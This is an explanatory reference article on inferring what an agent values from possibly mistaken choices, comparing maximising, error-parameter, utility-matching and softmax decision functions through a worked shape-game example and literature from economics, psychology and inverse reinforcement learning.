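# Inferring what an agent values when its choices may be mistaken: maximising, error-parameter and utility-matching assumptions

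## Why inferring values requires an assumption about mistakes

People work out what others want by watching what they do. If a friend declines a trip to a museum that is far away and expensive, he may not want to spend the money, may not want to travel, or may not like that museum. Jern and Kemp (2011) use this example in *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams* to show how easily people make such guesses. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all tried to turn this skill into a calculation, and every version has the same parts. The *chooser* is the agent (human or artificial) whose choices are on record. The *observer* is the person or program that infers from those choices what the chooser values. *Utility* is a number for how much the chooser values an option.

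People sometimes choose by mistake, so their choices don't always reflect what they value. In an example from Jern's textbook chapter *Social cognition*, Jules can take either a single peach or a bundle of an apple, an orange and a banana, and she takes the peach. If she likes all four fruits equally, the chapter's model of choice gives this a probability of about 0.12. If a peach is worth four times as much to her as any other fruit, the probability rises to about 0.73. Jules may therefore value peaches highly, or she may have made a mistake, in which case her choice is weak evidence of what she values. How far an observer favours either explanation depends on how often, and in what way, the observer expects Jules to make mistakes.

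AI researchers face this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means computing a reward function (the utilities of states or actions) from behaviour observed over time. The usual methods assume the chooser is at least roughly optimal. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, object that many choosers are still learning. They describe a film recommender whose user tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. A program that treated each early pick as the user's considered favourite would infer tastes she does not have.

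Developers of language models face the same question in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they fit a reward function to people's comparisons of a model's answers. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard practice is to assume that people pick the better answer more often than the worse one, and to fix in advance a single number for how consistently they do so.

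The chooser can also be a machine. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) inferred what three language models value from how they played games about shared money and shared resources. A model that pays little into the common pot may care little about the other player, or it may fail to look more than one round ahead or give too little weight to later benefits. Abels et al. warn that an observer who assumes perfect play will mistake these reasoning failures for preferences.

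### Bayes' rule applied to choices

The standard way to run the inference is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to get a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's actions. With choices as the evidence, it reads:

P(values | choices) ∝ P(choices | values) × P(values)

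The last term is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave to a set of values before seeing any choices. The middle term is the *likelihood*, the probability that a chooser with those values would have made the observed choices. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate set of values, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*, the probability the observer should now give to each set. The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and is used because the formula leaves out the rescaling.

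When a record contains several independent choices, the likelihood of a candidate set of values is the product of the probabilities those values give to each choice. In an example from Abels and colleagues, a player contributes four units. If a candidate set of values gives that contribution a probability of 0.3, the decision multiplies the likelihood of those values by 0.3. Values that consistently give high probabilities to the observed choices end up with a higher likelihood than those that don't.

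The formula does not show where a figure like 0.3 comes from, and utilities alone do not determine it. Someone who values a peach at 4 and a banana at 1 might take the peach every time, four times in five, or only when she is paying attention. The observer also needs a *decision function*, Jern and Kemp's term for a rule that gives the probability of each choice from the utilities of the options. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "behavioural model" for the same thing, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call it a "planner" in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

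Jern and Kemp's tests illustrate the need for a decision function. Alongside their own model, they tested a general-purpose program that learns which variables in a dataset influence which others but does not represent goals. The program did reasonably well at inferring what a player could see, but it could make no inference about what a player valued, because nothing in it connected actions to utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that the likelihood is undefined without some assumption about how the chooser gets from values to actions, and that an observer free to pick any decision function can make any set of utilities fit any behaviour.

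Taking choices at face value still requires a strong assumption about mistakes, namely that the chooser never makes them and always picks what is best for it.

### Three simple decision functions

Most options have uncertain results, so the decision function has to use *expected utility* (EU), the average of an option's possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Jern and Kemp give the example of Alice, who bets on the colour of a die before seeing how it lands. The die has five red sides and one blue, and she gets 1 point if her colour comes up and nothing otherwise. Betting on red has an expected utility of 5/6, and betting on blue 1/6.

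Three rules turn such numbers into probabilities of choice:

- **Utility-maximising:** P(option) = 1 if the option has the highest EU, and 0 otherwise. When k options tie for the highest, each gets 1/k.
- **Maximising with error:** P(option) = (1 − ε) × P(option under maximising) + ε/n, where n is the number of options and the *error parameter* ε is the probability that the chooser slips and picks at random.
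- **Utility-matching:** P(option) = EU(option) ÷ the sum of the EUs of all options.

If Alice maximises, she always bets on red. With ε = 0.1, she bets on red 95 per cent of the time, because half of her random picks are red. If she matches, she bets on red five times in six. Jern and Kemp take matching seriously because people in some experiments spread their choices roughly this way, even when always choosing the best option would earn them more.

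For a die with these odds, the rules differ only in how often Alice bets on the wrong colour, and an observer would reach the same conclusion about whether she likes winning whichever rule they assumed. In other cases, the conclusion can depend on the rule.

### The shape game

Jern and Kemp built a game in which an observer has to infer what a player cares about. The game uses three shapes and a machine with three boxes. In each round, the machine puts two different shapes into Boxes 1 and 2. The player sees both, then picks one of the three shapes for Box 3. The player's choice can match Box 1, Box 2, or neither.

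The score depends on a "judge card" laid over the machine at the end of the round. The player earns 10 points for each uncovered box that the chosen shape doesn't match. One card covers nothing, so both boxes count. Another covers Box 1, so only Box 2 counts. The last covers both, and then the player gets 10 points whatever the choice. The same card is used in every round of the game. The observer sees the shapes from every round but never the card, and has to work out which card it was.

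| The player's shape | Both boxes count | Only Box 2 counts | Neither box counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches neither box | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| matches Box 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| matches Box 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The card represents the player's values. A player with Box 1 covered has no reason to care what is in it, so when the observer asks which card the player has, this amounts to asking which boxes the player cares about. Because the player can see both boxes before choosing, the observer cannot attribute a match to ignorance.

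One record that Jern and Kemp composed for the game covers ten rounds. The player matches neither box in six rounds (1, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 10), Box 1 in three (4, 6 and 7) and Box 2 in one (8). Before the first round, all three cards are equally probable.

### One record, three conclusions

What follows applies each decision function to that record; the arithmetic is this reference's own.

An observer who assumes *maximising* concludes with probability 1 that the player cares about neither box, because the other two cards give the record a likelihood of zero. If both boxes counted, the player would always match neither, which earns 20 points, but the record has four matches. If only Box 2 counted, matching neither box and matching Box 1 would tie at 10 points, and the player would do each half the time. The player would never match Box 2, which scores nothing, but did so in round eight. If neither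 box counted, every shape would be worth 10 points and each option would have a probability of 1/3, so the likelihood of the whole record would be (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 in 100,000. That is tiny, but only its size relative to the other cards' likelihoods matters, and those are zero.

If the observer allows for *error*, with ε = 0.1, every option has some probability, since a slip can produce any shape, each with probability 0.1/3, or about 0.033. If only Box 2 counts, matching neither box and matching Box 1 now have a probability of 0.483 each, and matching Box 2 has 0.033. On this card, the record consists of nine likely choices and one slip, so its probability is 0.483⁹ × 0.033, or about 4.8 in 100,000. This is nearly three times the figure for the card on which neither box counts. The card on which both boxes count gives the record a low probability, because it would require four slips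 in ten rounds. The observer's best guess is now that the player cares about Box 2 only, with a probability of about 0.73.

An observer who assumes *matching* divides the points in each column of the payoff table by their sum. If both boxes count, the shares are 20/40, 10/40 and 10/40, so six full mismatches and four matches have a likelihood of 0.5⁶ × 0.25⁴, or about 6.1 in 100,000. If only Box 2 counts, the shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the zero rules the card out, as it did under maximising. If neither counts, each share is 1/3. The observer gives the card on which both boxes count a probability of about 0.78.

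| Assumed decision function | Both boxes count | Only Box 2 counts | Neither box counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1.69 (1.00) |
| Maximising with error, ε = 0.1 | 0.08 (0.01) | 4.80 (0.73) | 1.69 (0.26) |
| Matching | 6.10 (0.78) | 0 (0) | 1.69 (0.22) |

*Likelihood of the ten-round record, per 100,000, with the posterior probability of each card in brackets.*

So three observers with the same record and the same prior name three different cards, almost entirely because of round eight. After seven rounds, all of them would have said "Box 2 only", with probabilities of 0.94 (maximising), 0.93 (maximising with error) and 0.84 (matching). In round eight the player matches Box 2 once. The maximising observer takes this as proof that Box 2 does not matter. The observer who allows for error mostly discounts it as a slip. The matching observer has to switch from the Box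 2 card to the card that best explains why full mismatches are the most common choice.

Adding an error parameter does not settle the answer either, because the same rule can yield all three answers depending on the size of ε. With ε below about 0.03, a slip is so rare that the observer goes back to "neither box". Between about 0.03 and 0.48, "Box 2 only" is the most probable card. Above that, the player is picking at random about half the time or more, so four slips in ten rounds are no longer surprising and "both boxes" becomes the most probable. Few people would expect a player of such an easy game to be that careless.

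The observers would still not agree if they had a longer record of the same kind. If the game ran for 100 rounds with the same proportions (60 full mismatches, 30 matches with Box 1 and 10 with Box 2), each of the three would hold a different conclusion with a probability above 0.9999. More data makes an observer more confident in whatever the assumed decision function implies, even if it is wrong.

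The decision function also limits how much an observer can learn. A player who never errs shows which option is best but not how much worse the others are. If the player errs more often when options are close in value, those errors also reveal something about the size of the differences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this for choosers who improve with practice. An observer who assumes only that the chooser's average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero can learn which option is best, but is not guaranteed in general to recover the utilities. That guarantee does exist if the chooser's behaviour instead settles into a known pattern in which better options are chosen more often.

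### What the example leaves open

Jern and Kemp wrote the record of the ten rounds, which nobody played, so there is no hidden card to check the three answers against. Choosing between the answers requires arguing about the assumptions behind them.

Part of that argument concerns which decision function ordinary people assume when they watch somebody else choose. Jern and Kemp studied this question, and their participants mostly expected close to optimal play. Whether real players choose that well is a separate dispute, because observers could all assume maximising and be wrong.

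People also disagree about how much harm a wrong assumption does. In the shape game it changed the answer completely, but the game offers only three candidate sets of values and the record contains one very awkward round. Elsewhere, a mismatch between the assumed and actual decision functions could matter less, or its harm could go unnoticed. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that a model can predict a person's choices well and still fail to identify what the person values. They also want the observer to consider the cause of a mistake, such as a false belief or a strong temptation, which none of the three rules above allows for.

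Researchers still disagree about whether the observer must choose a decision function beforehand. Abels and colleagues treat it as partly unknown, and estimate the size of the errors and the values together from the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of behaviour alone can separate errors from values, and that the observer must bring in some outside assumption.

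## The first position: choosers maximise, apart from occasional slips

Maximising is the simplest decision function an observer can assume, and economists have long relied on it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring a consumer's preferences from her purchases instead of speculating about her state of mind. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she prefers the basket she bought. Economists call this approach *revealed preference*.

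The assumption that choosers maximise is appealing partly because evidence can refute it. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is not maximising any fixed set of utilities. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite record of purchases contains no loops of this kind, some utility function exists that the purchases maximise. The assumption also prevents observers from explaining away choices they disapprove of as mistakes. An observer who makes it has to accept, for example, that a smoker wants to smoke.

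Ng and Russell brought the assumption into computer science. Their *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) sets out to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". One intended use was learning a skill from an expert, where the assumption is reasonable because people pick teachers who perform well. The assumption also makes the mathematics manageable. In each state, the expert's action must lead to at least as much expected total reward as any alternative. These conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, which standard optimisation software can handle.

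Many reward functions make the expert's behaviour optimal, including one that is zero everywhere, since every action is then optimal. Ng and Russell therefore penalised large rewards, which favours a simple function with rewards in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. The assumption of an optimal expert has lasted. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's task as finding a reward function whose optimal behaviour matches the expert's.

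Maximising is most plausible when the best option is obvious and the chooser has had practice. Few people offered a choice between a £10 note and a £5 note take the £5. The shape game is nearly as easy for a player who can see both boxes.

### What one contrary choice does

People slip even in easy tasks, and an observer who assumes error-free maximising cannot recover from a slip. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee nine times and coffee once. As with the odd round in the shape game, the observer can only conclude that she doesn't care which she drinks. An error-free maximiser who preferred tea would never choose coffee, so Bayes' rule reduces the probability that she prefers tea to zero, and no later evidence can raise it, however often she chooses tea.

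Jern and Kemp used a version of the shape game in which the observer has to work out what the player could see. Their model assumed that players make no errors, so after a single odd round it assigned all probability to one card. But several participants explained that the round might have been a mistake.

Indifference cannot always reconcile inconsistent choices with the assumption that people choose without error. *Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice* (Woodford, 2019) discusses an experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble that cost 5 cents and gave an even chance of winning X cents, with X varying from trial to trial. At several middling values of X, one person accepted on some trials and refused on others. An error-free maximiser would do this only if the gamble and the 5 cents were worth exactly the same to him. If he prefers more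 money to less, that can be true at only one value of X. So if he never makes errors, his choices have a probability of zero under every plausible utility function.

### The formula with an error parameter

The usual repair keeps maximising and adds the error parameter ε. With n options and a single best one:

P(best option) = 1 − ε + ε/n

P(any other option) = ε/n

With ε = 0.1, the best of two options has a probability of 0.95, and the best of ten has 0.91.

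In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025), the rule softens the judgements that simulated players make when they infer each other's utilities from their moves. Some players are selfish, some are altruistic, and others are reciprocators, who value another player's payoff to the extent that they believe that player is a reciprocator too. In one game, Alice can give up 1 point so that Bob gets 3, or keep it. Bob initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to Alice being a reciprocator and 0.25 to each of the other types. If Alice has the same initial beliefs about Bob, only a selfish Alice would keep the point.

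If she keeps it and Bob makes no allowance for error, he becomes permanently certain that she is selfish. With ε = 0.1, he instead multiplies the selfish type's prior of 0.25 by 0.95 and the other two priors by 0.05. After rescaling, he gives a probability of 0.86 to Alice being selfish, 0.09 to her being a reciprocator who slipped and 0.05 to her being an altruist who slipped, so later generosity can change his mind. (Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' printed formula gives the intended action probability 1 − ε and every other action ε/n, which add up to slightly less than 1. Adding ε/n to the intended action corrects this.) Bob's assumption is also true by construction, because the simulated players maximise except for slips at a fixed rate, whereas an observer of real people has to guess both whether they maximise and whether they slip at a fixed rate.

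### Trembles, constant errors and lapses

The idea of a small, blind probability of error has roots in several fields, which wanted it for different purposes.

In game theory, the idea of occasional slips began as a thought experiment. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, wanted to rule out equilibria that hold only because nobody ever errs. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to change. In Econlib's summary, Selten imagined that each player sees a small chance of somebody's hand trembling, and kept the equilibria that survive such mistakes. The theorist lets that chance shrink towards zero, so its size hardly matters and nobody has to measure how often people err.

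Experimental economists had to measure how often people slip because they wanted to know which theory of choice under risk describes people best, and each theory makes exact predictions, some of which participants break. Researchers had usually counted the choices that agreed with each theory. Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, developed a method that also uses the choices that disagree, and applied it to 23 data sets. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, explain that the method assumes a person has the same probability of choosing the option she likes less on every question, whatever its content. This error rate counts only wrong choices. Half of all random picks between two options are right, so an error rate of 5 per cent corresponds to ε = 0.1.

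Psychologists who study perception use a similar quantity, the *lapse rate*. When people judge which of two lights is brighter, they make some errors even when the difference is obvious, because they blink, lose concentration or press the wrong button. In a model without lapses, such errors are almost impossible for someone with good eyesight, so fitting the model to them underestimates the person's eyesight. Including a lapse rate keeps a few careless answers from distorting this estimate, and it does the same for an observer's estimate of what someone values.

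### How ε limits the evidence in a choice

With two options, A and B, an observer who wants to know which one the chooser prefers can work with odds. If she prefers A, she takes A with probability 1 − ε/2. If she prefers B, she takes A with probability ε/2. Each time she takes A, the odds that she prefers it rise by the ratio of the two:

(1 − ε/2) ÷ (ε/2) = 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, when ε = 0.1

The utilities affect this ratio only by determining which option is best, so the evidence is 19 to 1 whether the chooser values A twice as much as B or two hundred times as much. Under this decision function, repeating the same offer therefore reveals nothing about how strong a preference is, but an observer can learn this by changing the options. In Mosteller and Nogee's experiment, for example, the value of X at which a person begins to accept shows how much the gamble is worth to him.

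More options make a choice more informative, since a random slip is less likely to land on any particular one. With n options and a slip probability of ε, a choice is 1 + n(1 − ε)/ε times as likely if the chosen option is best as it is if some other particular option is best. At ε = 0.1, this ratio is 28 to 1 for three options and 91 to 1 for ten.

When the choices are independent, each choice of A multiplies the odds that the chooser prefers A by 19, and each choice of B divides them by 19, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The odds are 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1, whether she takes A four times out of four or 52 times out of 100.

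The second result is absurd. A maximiser with ε = 0.1 would make about 5 contrary choices in a hundred, so after seeing 48 the observer should conclude that something is wrong with the assumption. Bayes' rule cannot reveal this, because it only compares the candidates the observer has supplied. If the observer adds indifference to the list, the 52–48 record overwhelmingly favours it. But a chooser with a slight preference for A might produce the same record, and this decision function cannot represent slight preferences.

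Under this rule, the chance of a mistake also does not depend on how bad the mistake is. A person choosing between £10 and £9.99 has a 5 per cent chance of taking the lower amount, and so does a person choosing between £10,000 and nothing. With more than two options, a slip is as likely to lead to the worst option as to the second best.

### Where the value of ε comes from

It is easiest to fix ε in advance, perhaps at 0.1 or 0.05. This works with very little data, but the conclusion may depend on the number chosen, as it did in the shape game.

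Another option is to fit ε to the choices. Carbone and Hey show what this involves for choices between two options. Let e be the probability of a wrong choice, and suppose that a set of utilities predicts all but m of N choices. The logarithm of the likelihood is

m ln(e) + (N − m) ln(1 − e)

which is highest when e = m/N. The fitted error rate is simply the share of choices the utilities get wrong. It follows that, as long as fewer than half the predictions fail, the best-fitting utilities are the ones with the fewest failures. If 12 choices in 100 go against the prediction, e is 0.12, ε is 0.24 and each choice carries odds of about 7 to 1.

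When ε is fitted to a short record with no contrary choices, it comes out as zero, and the model is again error-free maximising, which cannot recover from a slip. The fitted rate also depends on the theory of preferences used with it. A flexible theory can fit slips as if they were preferences, and a rigid one misclassifies real preferences as errors. Carbone and Hey acknowledge that they could be sure of the error structure only if they already knew their participants' true preferences.

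The observer can also treat ε as unknown, give it a prior, and average the likelihood over its possible values, which has a large effect on the odds. The table shows the odds that the chooser prefers A to B for the two records above, starting from even odds. The last row uses a uniform prior for ε between 0 and 1.

| How the observer sets ε | A chosen 4 times in 4 | A chosen 52 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
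| Fixed at 0.1 | 130,321 to 1 | 130,321 to 1 |
| Fitted to the record | certainty (ε = 0) | 1.4 to 1 |
| Averaged over a uniform prior | 31 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

Averaging gives the most sensible answers here. Four consistent choices are fairly good evidence, and a near-even split is hardly any. A contrary choice now counts against a preference for A and also suggests that the chooser errs often, which weakens the evidence from all her other choices. However, the observer needs a prior for ε, and that prior has a lot of influence when the record is short. A uniform prior is also pessimistic for an easy task, since it makes a chooser who picks at random half the time as likely as one who almost never slips.

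### Counting waste instead of slips

Afriat allowed for imperfect choices differently, with an *efficiency index* that measures how much money a consumer's inconsistencies waste rather than how often they occur.

A shopper buys apples and loaves. In week one, apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and she buys two apples and four loaves for £10. In week two the prices swap, and she buys four apples and two loaves, again for £10. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for £8. Revealed preference therefore implies that she prefers each basket to the other, which is a contradiction.

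Afriat's index relaxes the test. The observer infers that the shopper prefers the basket she bought only to baskets that would have cost less than some fraction of what she spent. The index is the highest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. For this shopper it is 0.8, so her choices make sense if she is willing to waste up to 20 per cent of her budget. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

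The index and ε can rank the same people differently. A shopper who contradicts herself constantly, but never by more than 1 per cent of her spending, has an index of at least 0.99, yet an observer who counts slips would call her very unreliable. If the two weeks above belong to an otherwise consistent record of 100 weeks, the index is at most 0.8. Dropping one week would remove the contradiction, so an observer who counts slips would put the error rate at about 1 per cent.

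The index measures the right thing for an observer who thinks that people ignore small losses and avoid large ones. But it is not a decision function, because it doesn't assign probabilities to choices. To use it in Bayes' rule, the observer must also assume how likely each amount of waste is.

### The objection that costly mistakes are rarer

Critics object that the error parameter makes serious mistakes as likely as trivial ones, when nobody expects a person to forgo £10,000 as often as she forgoes a penny. Game theorists noticed the problem soon after Selten introduced the tremble. Roger Myerson proposed a stricter test, *proper equilibrium*, in which severe mistakes are much less probable than harmless ones. Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2017), in *Fall back proper equilibrium*, complain that the thought experiment behind Myerson's test gives no reason why severe mistakes should be rarer.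 One possible reason is that avoiding mistakes takes concentration, and a sensible player will concentrate harder when more is at stake.

Woodford suggests a different reason, that people perceive the worth of an option imprecisely, much as they perceive quantities. In an experiment by Krueger, people judged at a glance which of two sheets of paper had more Xs typed on it. Their accuracy rose steadily with the size of the difference, with no sudden jump. To judge correctly three times in four, they needed a difference of about 3 when the reference sheet had 25 Xs and about 32 when it had 400. Mosteller and Nogee's data look similar. Their participant's acceptance rate rose gradually, whereas if he had maximised with ε = 0.1, it would have jumped from 5 to 95 per cent at a single value of X.

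The two explanations make different predictions in some cases. If errors come from imprecise perception, their frequency depends on how hard the options are to tell apart, so even serious mistakes can be common when the comparison is difficult. Both explanations imply that ε is not constant.

The constant error rate does better in a direct test than this might suggest. Carbone and Hey used the answers of 80 people to 100 questions about pairs of gambles, which each person answered twice, several days apart. They combined nine theories of preference with either a constant error rate or random noise in the comparison of the two gambles' values. With noise of this kind, a person rarely errs when the gap in value is wide. After a penalty for theories with more adjustable parameters, the constant rate generally fitted better, provided it was paired with a suitable theory of preference. The search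 method used for the constant-rate models could miss the best fit, so the test may have understated how well they fit.

But individuals differed sharply. For two of the first four people, all nine constant-rate models beat all nine noise models, and for another, eight of the top nine models were noise models. Carbone and Hey conclude that looking for one account of error to fit everyone would be seriously misleading.

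### Combining a lapse rate with a graded rule

A defender of ε can accept much of the objection and keep ε as a lapse rate that covers only errors unrelated to value. Errors that depend on the size of the preference then go into a graded rule, usually softmax, under which the agent chooses better options more often.

Yu, Siegel and colleagues (2021), in *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making*, built such a model for choices between earning more money and sparing a stranger electric shocks. The harmful option brought the chooser extra money (Δm) at the price of extra shocks for the stranger (Δs). Its value relative to the helpful option was

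ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where κ measures how averse the chooser is to causing harm. At κ = 0.8, she would give up as much as 4 units of money to spare the stranger one shock. The probability of the harmful choice was

P(harm) = (1 − 2ε) × 1/(1 + exp(−βΔV)) + ε

The fraction in the middle is the softmax rule for two options, and β sets how closely choices follow value. Here ε is the probability that the chooser ends up with the option she did not mean to take, so a value of 0.05 corresponds to 0.1 in the convention used above. The formula reduces to maximising with error when β is very large, and to the softmax rule when ε is zero. The probability of the harmful choice always lies between ε and 1 − ε.

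These limits matter most when a preference is strong. With β = 1 and ε = 0.05, a value difference of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better option under the softmax rule alone, and 2.4 to 1 under the combined rule. A difference of 10 gives odds of 22,000 to 1 under softmax alone, but only 19 to 1 under the combined rule. An observer using softmax alone would therefore let one careless keypress outweigh many considered choices.

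The combined model correctly predicted 89 per cent of participants' choices before they had watched another person's decisions, and 90 per cent afterwards. These figures do not separate lapses from close calls. When two options are nearly equal in value, a low β and a lapse explain an error equally well. An observer who wants to estimate both β and the lapse rate needs choices in which one option is clearly better, because only a lapse can readily explain an error there.

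## The second position: better options are chosen more often

Under a graded rule, the larger the gap in utility between two options, the more often the agent chooses the better one. Utility-matching and the softmax rule both fit this description, but they are different formulas, and writers often conflate them. *Social cognition*, for instance, describes people as choosing options in proportion to their utility and calls this the "softmax" assumption, but the formula it gives does not make the probabilities proportional to utility. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) uses "utility-matching" in the heading of an experiment whose model is softmax.

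### Ratios and differences

Utility-matching, as in the shape game, gives each option its share of the total utility. The softmax rule, for any number of options, is

P(option) = exp(β × U(option)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × U) over all options

Here U is utility (expected utility when outcomes are uncertain), exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and β is the rationality parameter. Economists call the softmax rule *logit*, and roboticists call a chooser who follows it *Boltzmann-rational*.

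With two options, A and B, matching gives odds of U(A)/U(B) in favour of A, and softmax gives odds of exp(β(U(A) − U(B))). So matching depends on the ratio of the utilities, while softmax depends on their difference. The first row of the table uses the payoffs from the shape game when both boxes count.

| Utilities of three options | Matching | Softmax, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 10 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |
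| 120, 110, 110 (100 added to each) | 0.35, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |
| 200, 100, 100 (each multiplied by 10) | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.9999, under 0.0001, under 0.0001 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |

Adding 100 to every utility doesn't change the differences between them, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. But it brings the ratios close to 1, so a matching chooser becomes almost indifferent. Matching therefore makes sense only if utility is never negative and has a true zero, as weight and length do. The utilities that economists derive from choices between gambles have no true zero, because adding 100 to all of them doesn't change which gamble a maximiser takes.

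Multiplying every utility by ten has the opposite effect, leaving matching unchanged but turning the softmax chooser into a near-perfect maximiser. Dividing β by ten would undo the change, because the formula contains β and U only as a product. A chooser with β = 0.1 who values two options at 20 and 10 behaves exactly like one with β = 0.05 who values them at 40 and 20. A value of β has meaning only once the scale of utility is fixed, which is a problem for observers who want to learn both from behaviour.

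### From random choice to maximising

At β = 0, every exponential equals 1, so all options are equally likely to be chosen. With utilities of 20, 10 and 10, the probability of choosing the best option is 0.33 at β = 0, 0.36 at β = 0.01, 0.58 at β = 0.1, 0.99 at β = 0.5 and 0.9999 at β = 1. As β grows without limit, the rule approaches maximising, with tied best options equally likely.

Matching has no such parameter, but it is a special case of the softmax formula. If the observer replaces each utility with its natural logarithm and sets β to 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm:

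exp(1 × ln U) = U

and what remains is matching. With other values of β, the same substitution gives probabilities proportional to U raised to the power β. At β = 2, the utilities 20, 10 and 10 give 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

Matching may have a basis in perception. People need a larger difference to tell large quantities apart, and Woodford describes a classical explanation, that the mind registers magnitudes on a roughly logarithmic scale. If a chooser sensed the values of options this way, with suitable noise, its choices would depend on the ratios between those values. Even then, matching requires the noise to be exactly the size that makes β equal to 1. The logarithmic scale is also only an approximation. In Krueger's experiment, the difference people needed grew about tenfold as the number of Xs grew sixteenfold, whereas a strictly logarithmic scale predicts that it would also grow sixteenfold.

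Unlike maximising with error, a graded rule lets an observer learn how strong a preference is from repeated choices between the same two options. Someone who chooses A over B 52 times in 100 slightly prefers A. Under softmax with β = 0.1, the difference in utility is ln(52/48) ÷ 0.1, or 0.8 units. If she chooses A 73 times, the difference is about 10 units.

For the ten-round record from the shape game, softmax with β = 0.1 leaves the observer undecided. The probability is 0.47 that both boxes count, 0.42 that only Box 2 counts and 0.11 that neither does. The "Box 2 only" card survives round eight, which ruled it out under matching, because softmax gives the player's choice in that round a probability of 0.16. (With β above about 0.12 "Box 2 only" takes the lead, and above about 0.4 "neither" does.)

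### Luce's choice axiom

McFadden (1976) warned in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that a researcher can fit the softmax formula to data without any theory of why people would choose that way. Defenders of the formula have offered several such theories.

The psychologist Duncan Luce gave the first in his book *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). He proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose a woman chooses tea twice as often as coffee. If the café adds juice, she may drink less of both, but under Luce's *choice axiom* she still chooses tea twice as often as coffee. Economists call this property the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

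The axiom fixes the form of the decision function. If coffee has a strength of 1, tea has a strength of 2, and juice has a strength of 1 if she takes it as often as coffee. Because the odds between any two drinks are the same on every menu, these three numbers determine the probabilities of all her choices. From the full menu, she takes tea with probability 2/4 and the others with probability 1/4 each. In general, the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of the options on the menu. Decision Science News, in a notice on Luce's work, calls this the ratio rule.

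But an option's strength only describes how often someone chooses it, and the observer still has to relate that strength to utility. If strength equals utility, the ratio rule is utility-matching. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), a paper on how robots should model people, derives softmax from the same rule by making strength an exponential function of reward. Luce's axiom therefore supports both rules equally, and a defender of softmax needs a separate reason for the exponential.

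### Influences the observer cannot see

The economist McFadden (1972) explained softmax as the result of maximising in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper published as a book chapter in 1974. He assumed that the chooser always takes the option she values most. Her total utility for an option is U plus an amount the observer can't see, which varies from option to option and from one occasion to the next. The probability that she takes A is then the probability that A has the highest total.

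That probability depends on how the unseen amounts vary. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the case in which they are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. If σ is the scale of that distribution, the result is

P(option) = exp(U(option)/σ) ÷ the sum of exp(U/σ) over all options

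which is the softmax rule with β = 1/σ. The more the unseen influences vary, the more random the choices look from outside. With β = 0.1, σ is 10 and the unseen amounts have a standard deviation of about 13 units, more than the 10-point gap between the best shape and the others in the game.

Unseen influences plausibly affect many everyday choices. Jern and colleagues point out that someone picking a sweet may be thinking about calories, wanting a change or trying not to waste food. It is harder to think of an unseen influence that would be worth 13 points to a player whose score depends only on the shapes.

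Woodford notes that economists often treat the random term as a real change in taste, so that whatever a person chooses is what she wants most at that moment. On his own account of imprecise perception, much of it may instead be error in judging the options. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so a record of choices cannot show which is correct. But the interpretation determines whether a person who chose the option with the lower U made a mistake, and hence whether preventing the choice would have helped her.

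### Randomness as a default, or as a saving

Another argument for the exponential starts from *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. It is −Σ P ln P, which is 0 when one option is certain and highest when all are equally probable. Suppose that the choice probabilities maximise expected utility plus σ times entropy. Setting the derivative for each option to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

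ln P(option) = U(option)/σ + a constant

and taking exponentials gives softmax, again with β = 1/σ. For utilities of 20, 10 and 10 and σ = 10, always taking the best option scores 20 on this combined measure. Picking at random scores 24.3, and softmax scores 25.5, the highest possible.

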